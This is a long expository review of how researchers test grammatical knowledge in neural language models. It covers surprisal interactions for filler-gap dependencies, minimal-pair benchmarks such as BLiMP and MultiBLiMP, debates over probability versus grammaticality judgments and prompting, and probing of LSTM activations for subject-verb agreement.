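Comparing only two of the sentences can mislead. In the pair with "what", the phrase has 9 bits of surprisal in the ungrammatical sentence and 10 in the grammatical one, which would suggest that the network learned the rule backwards. But "at" may be less common after "devoured" than after "gazelle", whatever came earlier. In the pair with a gap, "what" lowers the surprisal from 13 bits to 10, which would suggest that the network learned the rule correctly. But "what" might make phrases like "at sunrise" more likely with or without a gap.

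The interaction removes both problems by asking whether the effect of the filler depends on the gap:

(S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)) − (S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap))

Here the interaction is (9 − 8) − (10 − 13) = 4 bits. If "what" lowered the surprisal of "at sunrise" by 3 bits in every sentence, the number in the lower left cell would be 5 instead of 9, and the interaction would be (5 − 8) − (10 − 13) = 0. Any effect of "devoured at" on its own also cancels, because it adds the same amount to both sentences with a gap. The invented result is realistic in size, since *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) gives about 4 bits as typical for simple sentences of this kind.

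Wilcox and colleagues found clear positive interactions in both Google's and Gulordava's LSTMs, whether the gap was a subject, an object or the object of a preposition. A 5-gram model, which relies on counts of sequences of up to five words, had an interaction of exactly zero. Adding up to 12 words between filler and gap weakened the interaction little or not at all. The interaction shrank, however, when the filler already belonged to an earlier gap, as in "I know what devoured at sunrise".

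They also tested islands, which are parts of a sentence that can't contain the gap for a filler outside them. "I know what she thinks he devoured" is fine, but "I know what she left before he devoured" is not, because the clause starting with "before" is an island. A network that follows this restriction should show a much smaller interaction in islands. The LSTMs showed this reduction for three of the four kinds of island tested. The design has since become standard, including for experiments that change a model's internal state.

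### Passing several conditions at once

An interaction adds two effects together, so one large effect can hide the absence of the other. A network could reach an interaction of 4 bits by giving lower surprisal to gaps after "what", while giving "a gazelle" no extra surprisal in "what the lion devoured a gazelle". Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, therefore tested for each effect separately. Their filler-gap tests count an item as correct only if the object ("a gazelle") has higher surprisal after "what" than after "that", and the phrase after a gap has lower surprisal after "what" than after "that".

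They assembled 34 tests, most with 20 to 30 items, covering agreement, words like "ever", garden paths, unfinished clauses, nested clauses and long-distance dependencies. A network passes an agreement item only if it prefers the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. A network that always preferred plural verbs would score 50% on ordinary minimal pairs but 0% on these items. Random guessing would score about 25% overall.

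To separate the effects of model design and training data, Hu and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network and a 5-gram model on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of newspaper text. Perplexity was a poor guide to the syntactic scores. With the largest training set, the plain LSTM had a perplexity of 57 and the network grammar 70, so the LSTM was better at predicting words. Yet *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020), a companion study, notes that even the best of these LSTMs had a lower syntactic score than the worst of the network grammars. This extends Kuncoro and colleagues' finding on agreement to a much wider range of grammar.

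Within this range, the kind of network mattered more than the amount of text. A Transformer of the GPT-2 design trained on 14 million tokens scored about as well as OpenAI's released GPT-2, which was trained on over a hundred times as much data. But the small model had an advantage, because it used the released model's division of words into pieces. When it was trained on whole words instead, its perplexity stayed good but its syntactic score dropped sharply. The conclusion about data also can't be extended far beyond 42 million tokens. The highest score belonged to GPT-2-XL, a large Transformer with no training on sentence structure.

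### Sixty-seven thousand pairs

The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), covers more of English, but its test is simpler. It uses templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words to generate 1,000 pairs for each of 67 kinds of contrast. The scoring is the same as Marvin and Linzen's, so random answers earn 50%.

The researchers checked the materials by asking 20 people to judge five pairs of each kind. The majority choice matched the intended answer for 96.4% of the pairs, while individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. Models are usually compared with the second figure, which includes people's slips, so a model that beats it doesn't necessarily have better grammar than people. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with the acceptable wording first in each example.

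| Phenomenon | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | many girls insulted themselves / herself | 48 | 92 | 100 | 98 |
| Verbs and their objects | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 72 | 73 | 78 | 90 |
| Pronoun reference | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64 | 74 | 80 | 87 |
| Control and raising | there was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 69 | 67 | 81 | 84 |
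| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70 | 85 | 93 | 92 |
| Ellipsis | one important book and Stacey cleans a few / one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 37 | 68 | 87 | 85 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60 | 74 | 81 | 87 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 80 | 89 | 84 | 97 |
| Islands | which bikes is John fixing / which is John fixing bikes | 57 | 47 | 71 | 85 |
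| Words like "ever" | the truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 46 | 52 | 79 | 88 |
| Quantifiers | no boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 54 | 65 | 71 | 87 |
| Subject-verb agreement | these casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| All | | 61 | 70 | 82 | 89 |

GPT-2 was close to people on agreement and well behind on islands and quantifiers. The filler-gap score of 81% combines two very different results. The models mostly succeeded when the unacceptable sentence lacked a gap it needed, and failed when it contained a gap it shouldn't have, so they had learned at best half of the dependency. Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating a good score on one phenomenon as proof of human-like knowledge, and recommend designs like the two-by-two design for islands.

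*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also objects that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Implausibility alone shouldn't favor either sentence in a pair, because both describe the same odd event. The lack of variety seems more serious, since a thousand pairs from one template may all test the same narrow pattern.

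BLiMP also estimated how much training text LSTMs and a Transformer would need to match human performance on islands and words like "ever". It trained them on increasing amounts of text, up to 83 million tokens, and extrapolated from their slow improvement to get a figure of well over 10²⁰ tokens. That estimate now looks too high, since GPT-2, trained on an estimated 8 billion tokens, was already much closer to human performance than the trend implied.

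### Current scores in English and other languages

Language models have little room left to improve on English agreement. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested 42 models, and the largest model of each family scored between 96.0% and 99.5% on the English pairs. Models now do nearly as well on English words like "ever", which early models handled very badly. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 multilingual models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them scored between 98.1% and 99.1%. It used only 212 English pairs, so each model made between two and four mistakes.

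At this level, faults in the test begin to matter. Reviewers of a sample of the English pairs in BLiMPPI judged that 30% lacked the intended contrast. The overall rate was probably lower, because the sample deliberately included the pairs on which models were most confidently right or wrong. The researchers then corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

MultiBLiMP contains 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages, which test the agreement of verbs and participles with their subjects in number, person or gender. Jumelet and colleagues took real sentences from collections that linguists had analyzed and used a program to change the form of one word in each. They first checked in the same collections that the change breaks a rule. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, so both sentences in a pair based on that contrast would be grammatical.

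The two best models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, averaged 90.2% across all languages. In the 60% of languages with the least text on the web, they averaged 81.1% and 78.3%. The lower scores seem to come more from the training data than from the languages themselves, since small models with about 125 million parameters, each trained on a single language, were significantly better than every large model in 14 languages. Part of the gap may be unrelated to grammar, because models also did worse when the correct verb form was split into more tokens than the incorrect one.

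As in older studies, attractors reduce a model's preference for the correct form, but greater distance between subject and verb does not. Further training to turn a model into a chat assistant lowered accuracy by about 3 points, so a model's score depends on which version the researchers tested.

Agreement is also among the easier parts of grammar. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP fairly simple and contrasts it with a 2023 Japanese test, in which scores on long-range dependencies fell as low as 17%. Güven and colleagues found that scores on negation-dependent words ranged from 78% to 98% in Czech and from 76% to 96% in Dutch, depending on the model.

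All of these scores come from models that anyone can download. The standard test needs the probability of every word in a sentence, and companies that return only generated text don't provide those probabilities. One could have such a model continue "the keys to the cabinet" many times and count the verbs, but a word with a surprisal of 20 bits would appear only about once in a million attempts. The usual substitute is to ask the model which sentence is grammatical. This is a different test, since the model has to interpret a question about language and might draw on grammar textbooks in its training data. In studies that Jumelet and colleagues cite, the results depend strongly on model size. Asking gave worse results than comparing probabilities in earlier work, but better results for larger models. The near-perfect scores therefore can't be assumed to hold for closed commercial models,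 although it would be surprising if the strongest of them did worse on English agreement.

### What surprisal misses about readers

Surprisal predicts reading time fairly well for ordinary text. Wilcox and colleagues (2020) found a nearly linear relationship between the two, and models with better perplexity generally predicted reading times better. But once they controlled for perplexity, a model's score on the 34 syntactic tests made no significant difference to how well it predicted reading times, so a model's grammar can become more humanlike without improving those predictions.

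Garden-path sentences show a larger discrepancy. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) had people press a button to reveal each word of a sentence, a method that can't distinguish slow reading from wanting to go back. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reused the sentences but recorded the eye movements of 368 readers. For example, it compared "the suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial" with a version containing "who was sent".

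Everyone also read 40 ordinary sentences. The researchers used these to estimate how much each additional bit of surprisal affects reading, and used that rate to predict the extra difficulty at words like "deserves". They repeated this with 409 sets of surprisals from LSTMs, Transformers, network grammars and other models. The table shows how much difficulty the ambiguity added, averaged over three kinds of garden path.

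| Measure at the critical word | Readers | Largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Time on the word before jumping back | 51 ms | 6 ms |
| Increase in how often readers jumped back | 92% | 8% |
| Time until readers who jumped back got past the word | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal thus accounts for a reader's first pass over a difficult word if the reader then moves on. It accounts for very little of the rereading, or of the first pass when the reader is about to go back.

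A better language model is unlikely to close the gap, since models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller effects. A different formula for converting surprisal alone into reading time would not help either, because words with similar surprisal can take very different times to read. Among words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back at earlier text took about 800 ms to get past the word in ordinary sentences and about 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences.

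*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) responds to this argument. It reports that models given extra training to match human reading times on garden-path sentences also captured the slowdowns on new ones, without losing their general abilities. So some set of word probabilities can fit the reading times. But those probabilities come partly from the human data they are meant to explain, and the study raises the question of what evidence could then count against the theory.

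Timkey and colleagues suggest that readers go back when they fail to fit a word into the sentence and have to revise their analysis. *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors in reanalysis* (Clark, Levy and Gibson, 2026) offers some support. When a sentence seemed to contain a mistake, readers' eyes tended to return to where the mistake probably was. A standard language model, by contrast, computes one probability distribution per position and never returns to an earlier word to revise its output.

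High surprisal at "tripped" is therefore good evidence that a network's predictions favored the wrong analysis, but it doesn't show that the network recovers from the error as a person does. This limitation doesn't affect the conclusions about syntactic state, which depend only on how a network's own surprisal changes between conditions, not on how much each bit of surprisal adds to a person's reading time.

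## What a difference in probability says about grammar

### Likely sentences and grammatical ones

The minimal-pair tests described so far treat a difference in probability as a sign of grammatical knowledge. Linguists have had a reason to distrust this inference since 1957, when Noam Chomsky contrasted "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although nobody had a reason to say it, with the ungrammatical "furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He argued that if we ranked word sequences by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list.

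Language models have no obvious way to represent the difference between a likely sentence and a grammatical one. They give every sequence of words a probability above zero, whereas on some theories an ideal grammar would rule out ungrammatical sequences completely. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, quote a critic who calls this difference "entirely foreign" to such models. The commentary *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) similarly objects that the models are probabilistic and analyze flat strings of words, while human language works in a fundamentally different way.

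In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) tested the objection. People can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. They argue that if surprisal is informative about grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall below some threshold and ungrammatical ones above it. The best threshold they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, two older OpenAI models. When other researchers had compared the same sentences in minimal pairs, the same probabilities had given nearly perfect scores on most constructions.

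### Messages and mistakes

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a simple account of where sentences come from. A writer has a message and puts it into words, usually grammatically but sometimes with an error. The probability of a sentence s is then a sum over every message m that could lie behind it and over both outcomes g, where g is 1 for a grammatical wording and 0 for a faulty one:

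P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The last factor is the probability that someone expresses this message. The middle one is the probability that they get the grammar right or wrong, and the first is the probability that the message then comes out in these words. To keep the mathematics simple, the account gives each message only one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages.

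Under some further assumptions, a grammatical sentence gets nearly all of its probability from its own message. A sentence with one error gets nearly all of its probability from the message the writer meant to express. If ε is the probability of an error and K is the number of different errors the writer could have made, then

P(good sentence) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(bad sentence) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m)

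When both sentences have the same message, P(m) cancels and the good sentence is K/ε times as probable as the bad one. If ε is 1/100 and K is 10, the good sentence is 1,000 times as probable, a gap of about 10 bits, whether the message is about keys or colorless ideas.

When two sentences are unrelated, the probabilities of their messages don't cancel. Suppose one message has a probability of one in a million and another of one in ten billion. The faulty wording of the first has a probability of about one in a billion, so it is ten times as probable as the correct wording of the second. A threshold between their probabilities would accept the faulty sentence and reject the correct one, even if the model's probabilities were perfect.

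No threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for any language model. If an ungrammatical sentence has a probability of one in a billion, at most a billion sentences can be equally or more probable, because the probabilities of all sentences can't add up to more than 1. But a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so nearly all of them must be less probable than this ungrammatical one. Even a model with perfect grammar would therefore fail the test proposed by Leivada and colleagues, if the test is taken literally.

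Models almost always write grammatically, yet their probabilities fail to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but their own account seems to explain it. In the invented example, only about one sentence in a hundred contains an error, so a model that generates text from these probabilities will rarely make one. An ungrammatical sentence can still be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is much more common.

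### One moon or several

The paper's main example combines "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight resulting sentences are grammatical: "the moon emerges", "a moon emerges" and "the moons emerge". People write about one moon more often than about several, so "the moons emerge" has the least probable message of the three. GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentences lower surprisal on average than the ungrammatical ones, but it also tended to give lower surprisal to sentences with "moon" than to sentences with "moons". As a result, it assigned "the moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "the moon emerge".

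This doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks the agreement rule. Someone who wrote "the moon emerge" most likely meant "the moon emerges", so the test compares a common message containing an error with a rare message that has none. The same can happen with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "he went to the store herself". A model may well assign the second a higher probability, because people write about someone male far more often than about anyone called Cordelia.

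It is harder to say exactly which pairs are fair. Hu and colleagues define a minimal pair as a good and a bad sentence that share a message and are one error apart, and they count seven such pairs among the eight sentences. One of the seven is "the moons emerge" with "the moon emerge", where GPT-2 prefers the bad sentence. Their definition also requires that the bad sentence almost certainly express the good sentence's message, but "the moon emerge" can't be almost certainly about one moon and also almost certainly about several. So they seem to count more pairs than their definition allows.

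The derivation avoids this problem by assuming that, in every pair, other messages that could have produced the bad sentence through a single error add about the same proportion to its probability. "The moons emerge" violates this assumption because a much more probable message is just as close to the ungrammatical sentence it is paired with. Researchers therefore can't guarantee a fair pair by changing only one word, and must also judge what the bad sentence was probably meant to say. Agreement tests usually change the verb, not the noun, which helps because the noun still indicates how many things the sentence is about. But "the moons emerges" could still come from a writer who meant one moon and added a stray "s".

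The argument depends on several other assumptions:

- Errors are rare.
- The probability of an error doesn't vary much from message to message. Hu and colleagues concede that sentences with several nested clauses may attract more errors.
- The sentences tested are not surrounded by much more probable ones that a slip or two would turn into them.
- The model has learned a reasonably accurate probability distribution over real text.

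This account describes how writers produce text, not how a model computes its predictions. A model could learn these probabilities without containing anything that corresponds to a message or to grammaticality. The account justifies treating a model's preference within a well-matched pair as sensitivity to the grammatical contrast, but the model may have acquired that sensitivity through a shortcut.

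### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from their account and tested them on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, most of them from existing collections such as BLiMP. For each language they used a small GPT-2-type model and a larger Llama 3 model (70 billion parameters for English, 8 billion for Chinese).

The first prediction is that the probabilities of the good and bad sentences in minimal pairs rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. If grammaticality alone determined probability, all bad sentences would have about the same probability, close to zero. The correlation was strong in both languages. It generally weakened when the two sentences of a pair were further apart in meaning, as measured by a separate model that represents each sentence as a list of numbers. However, this prediction is fairly easy to satisfy. The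 probabilities of two sentences that share all but one word depend on many of the same factors, so even a model with no grasp of grammar would probably show some correlation.

The second prediction is that when two sentences convey the same message, a larger difference in the probabilities a model gives them should go with a larger difference in how acceptable people find them. The English test used 1,883 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese test used 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. Some of the pairs were not real minimal pairs. For example, one article contrasted a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "the submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The researchers therefore excluded the quarter of the pairs whose sentences differed most in wording.

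Differences in probability correlated with differences in ratings in both languages. In English, the correlation weakened as the sentences in a pair grew further apart in meaning, as predicted, but in Chinese there was no clear sign of this. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how well they matched, that Chinese ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the model used to compare meanings was worse in Chinese. The small number of Chinese pairs may be enough to explain the result. The researchers divided the pairs into ten groups by closeness in meaning, so each Chinese correlation was calculated from about 20 pairs at most.

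The third prediction is that probability separates good and bad sentences poorly once they are no longer in pairs. The researchers tested this only in English, by pooling the sentences of each collection and computing the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Besides raw probability they tried four corrected scores, including the syntactic log-odds ratio:

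SLOR(s) = (1/N) × Σ [log P(wᵢ | preceding words) − log P(wᵢ)]

SLOR compares each word's probability in context with its overall frequency, then averages the result over the sentence, so that a sentence doesn't score lower just because it is long or contains rare words. SLOR and average log probability per word did best, but no score reached an area under the curve above 0.75. When the test used pairs of sentences, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

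The gap between 0.75 and 80% is smaller than one might expect from the argument. Both figures measure how often a good sentence scores higher than a bad one, and guessing would give 50% for each, so correcting for length may recover a good part of the advantage of pairing. However, the 0.75 is an upper limit, and raw probability did worse. Critics would also expect poor separation, since a model that knew no grammar would produce it. The third result therefore answers an objection, but the evidence that models know grammar has to come from the pairs.

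Models may nevertheless contain information about the grammaticality of single sentences that their probabilities don't show. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe to recognize grammatical sentences from a model's activations. The probe could outperform probability on both minimal pairs and unpaired sentences, and a probe trained on English also outperformed probability in other languages. If models do contain this information, failure to find a probability threshold is evidence of the limits of probability as a measure, more than of a gap in what the model has learned.

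### Asking the model

A more obvious way to test whether a model knows a single sentence is grammatical is to ask it. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) did this in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* with text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. They chose eight constructions, such as agreement across an attractor, nested clauses and the order of adverbs, and wrote five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each of the 80 sentences.

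The models were right 59.0%, 55.6% and 57.0% of the time. They answered "yes" to about three-quarters of the questions, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Text-davinci-003, for example, accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences but also most of the ungrammatical ones. Each model judged each sentence ten times, and on average about two of those answers differed from its usual one. Counting only the usual answers didn't help, because it raised the share of "yes" from 74.7% to 85.0%.

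Dentella and colleagues gave the same sentences to 80 native speakers. People did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences but much better on ungrammatical ones, and their answers became more accurate and more stable with repetition. A difference in procedure may have helped them. Each person saw only one construction, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples repeated ten times in random order, so they had many chances to compare them. The experiment therefore isn't a pure test of judging sentences in isolation.

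A "no" from a model is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have understood the question. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct measurements of a model's probabilities with its answers to prompts. For example, researchers can directly measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". They can also put the phrase into a question about which word is most likely to come next, and measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. The two methods would give the same probabilities if the model's answers perfectly reflected its own predictions, but nothing in its training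 guarantees this.

They compared the two methods on six models: three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models, including both davinci models. One task was to predict the last word of a sentence, and another was to choose between a plausible and an implausible last word, as in "the archer released the arrow" and "the archer released the interview". For grammar they used 735 minimal pairs from BLiMP and from the test suites described earlier. They asked the models to say whether each sentence by itself was good English and, separately, to choose the better sentence of each pair. They worded every question in three ways.

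Reading probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case, and the exceptions were all in the two word-prediction tasks. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the answers matched the directly measured probabilities. Asking about one sentence at a time gave the direct method an advantage, because only that method compared the two sentences in a pair. But the direct method also did better when the question presented both sentences, so this advantage doesn't explain the whole difference. Pairing also helped with the questions, where every model that did better than chance was more accurate when it chose between two sentences than when it judged them separately.

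Hu and Levy conclude that failure on such questions isn't good evidence that a model lacks a grammatical rule. Dentella and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden of proof unfairly. If any test that works for people can be dismissed as unsuitable for models, they argue, nobody could refute the claim that models have humanlike language. Their reply would be strong if models always passed minimal-pair tests, but Marvin and Linzen's LSTM failed many of them and GPT-2 scored well below people on some, so these tests can also count against a model.

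### The same 80 sentences again

*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the 2023 experiment. It paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested and compared the probabilities of the two. Both davinci models scored at or close to 100% on every construction except deeply nested clauses. People also had trouble with these, judging only 47.1% of them correctly.

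People also accepted a sentence more often the lower its surprisal was compared with its partner's, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. Some of the apparent human errors look more like real variation between speakers than like tiredness or slips. For example, people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the 2023 study had labeled ungrammatical, in 43% of judgments, and some accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun.

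The reanalysis then repeated the questioning, giving the models the same instruction that people had seen in the original experiment, which was to press one key for "correct" and another for "not correct". The original prompts had not restricted the models' answers. With the new instruction, the preference for "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The two davinci models still scored close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the 2023 study had not tested, did better than people by the original labels. The poor scores in 2023 were due partly to the wording of the prompts and partly to the limitations of those particular models, so they don't support a general conclusion about language models.

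Leivada and colleagues also raised several objections to the reanalysis. Over half of its sentences were new, so it was not purely a reanalysis. It compared people's judgments of single sentences with models' preferences between two sentences, although Hu and Levy themselves had warned that judgments and probabilities differ. The researchers also accepted some strange answers. When one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", they counted this as the answer "C", for "correct".

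The new sentences seem harmless, because without partners there is no way to control for the message. The complaint that people and models did different tasks is more serious. It doesn't affect the finding that the models distinguish these constructions, but it weakens the claim that they do so in a humanlike way, which should be tested by giving people and models the same task. In the BLiMP study and in Marvin and Linzen's, people chose between the two sentences of a pair, so this fairer comparison exists for other materials.

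### Larger models are better at answering

Later studies have found different results for large models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs, both by comparing probabilities and by asking the models eight differently worded questions. All the models did better than chance with both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when probabilities were compared, while those with 70 billion or more were more accurate when asked.

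The two methods often failed on different pairs. Song and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sets of answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they agree completely. They found a kappa of about 0.25. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 pairs wrong with each method. A kappa of 0.25 means that about three pairs are wrong with both methods, compared with one if the errors were unrelated. A high score with one method is therefore little help in predicting which pairs the model will get wrong with the other.

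They also tested whether a model that answers a question about grammar is reporting its own probabilities. If it is, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. But a model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models about as well as they predicted its own. Large models can evidently answer questions about grammar correctly, but they don't seem to do so using the probabilities they write with.

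Hu and Levy had suggested that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, a model's probabilities would be its competence and its answers to questions its performance. That fits small models, whose probabilities seem more accurate than their answers. In the largest models, however, the answers are more accurate, which is a problem for the suggestion because performance shouldn't exceed the competence behind it.

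*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) offers another interpretation, based on tests of emphasis rather than syntax in newer models. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, such as capitals and bold type, and tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

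Comparing probabilities gave above-chance results for every model, and small models did better on this test than when asked questions. But the three largest Gemma 4 models were much more accurate when asked which sentence was better. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasize words this way unprompted, so any sentence with such a marker is improbable, which makes the grammatical contrast harder to detect. When a question already contains both sentences, the model doesn't have to produce anything unusual.

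To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Both methods became less accurate, but comparing probabilities lost proportionally more accuracy. Asking for a choice was significantly better in more than twice as many cases as before. Pasternak compares probabilities to producing language and questions to understanding it, and sees no need to decide which one measures a model's real knowledge.

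We don't yet know how far these results extend to ordinary grammar in other languages. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies the comparison between probabilities and questions to Ukrainian but uses subject-verb agreement only as a control, because current models already handle it well.

### What makes a test fair

Comparing probabilities within pairs matched in meaning is still the best-supported behavioral measure of whether a model distinguishes a grammatical form from an ungrammatical one. Its weakest point may now be the labels that mark which sentence in each pair is grammatical. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points out that templates and other automatic methods produce pairs whose intended contrast native speakers don't share. Having people check every pair is slow and expensive, so researchers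 are tempted to use language models instead. The study found that this makes the tests easier for language models, using pairs with 12 to about 20 human judgments each, far more than most collections have.

Questions are a useful second measure for large models if researchers control for the wording and the order of the options. Correct answers are evidence that the model can tell the sentences apart, but wrong answers are much weaker evidence that it can't, especially in small models.

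The sides still disagree about whether people's ability to judge single sentences should be the standard. Leivada and colleagues hold that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so a measure that only compares sentences misses what grammaticality is. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues answer that a test has to suit the system being tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) likewise warns against applying human standards to models without a good reason. The human standard is appropriate when the claim is that models judge sentences as people do, and raw probability doesn't meet it. But a fair set of sentence pairs is enough to show that a model has learned a particular contrast, such as agreement across an attractor.

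## Inside one recurrent network

### From scores to activations

By the end of 2018, the evidence on agreement fitted two accounts, one in which networks use sentence structure and one in which they rely on shortcuts. The LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia usually chose the right verb even in nonsense sentences, as a network that uses structure would. But Kuncoro and colleagues had shown that agreeing with the first noun often gives the right answer, and Linzen and Leonard had found errors that seemed to come from a shortcut. More tests of the same kind could settle only part of the question, because a control for the first-noun rule can't detect other shortcuts, and a network that fails the control may still use structure some of the time.

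Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, pointed out that this debate had relied mostly on "behavioural" evidence, with researchers treating the LSTM as a black box and inferring its abilities from its scores. Lakretz and colleagues wanted to know how the network arrives at a verb form, and they took their approach from neuroscience. Unlike neuroscientists, they could record every unit and switch any of them off.

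In 2016 Linzen and colleagues had already plotted the activations of their 50-unit network, the one trained directly on verb number, as it processed beginnings like "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". It predicted the right verb number for all 40 beginnings with "of" and 37 of the 40 with "that". Unit 1 tracked the number of "toys" throughout "of the boy". In the version with "that", it reset at "that" and then tracked the number of "boy".

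In a longer example, the network predicted a plural verb after "the houses that the man from the office across the street", where the verb should be singular. Unit 1 had gradually lost the effect of "that", but unit 0 still had a distinct activation showing that the network was inside a clause. Unit 46 held the grammatical number of "houses", and unit 27 followed the most recent noun. So the network still had some of the information it needed when it made the error. A plot of the activations can show this, unlike a score of right or wrong, but it can't show which units affect the output. Linzen and colleagues wrote that their analysis "only scratches the surface".

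Interest in such analysis grew quickly. In October 2018, Linzen and two colleagues held the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of neural networks for language. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) report 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. They say the motive was that neural networks had made language technology more accurate but typically harder to understand. Behavioral work, including specially built test sets, was a large part of the workshop, but the best-paper award went to a study that used probes to follow agreement through an LSTM.

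### Correcting the network halfway through a sentence

That study, *Under the Hood* by Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), examined the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units. At each word, every unit has a hidden activation, a memory cell (its place in the LSTM's second running list) and three gates. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of these five sets of numbers in each layer, ten in all, to predict whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural.

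They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the network chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one. Averaged over all positions in the sentence, the probe on the second layer's memory cells was 91% accurate when the network was right and 65% accurate when it was wrong. The corresponding figures for the first layer were 76% and 58%.

To find out when the information goes wrong, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at every other position. They used sentences with five words between subject and verb, the third of which was an attractor. Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly elsewhere, while those trained in between worked well on each other's positions. A probe trained at one position would work at all of them if the network stored number in the same form throughout,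 so the network seems to represent number in at least two ways, one right at the subject and another that lasts through the following words.

In sentences where the network made an error, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy was below chance. So attraction only partly explains the errors, and the network often starts with a poor record of the subject's number. The 2016 paper suggests one possible reason, since some of its network's errors involved subjects whose number is hard to determine, as in "Japanese aircraft make three dive-bombing attacks".

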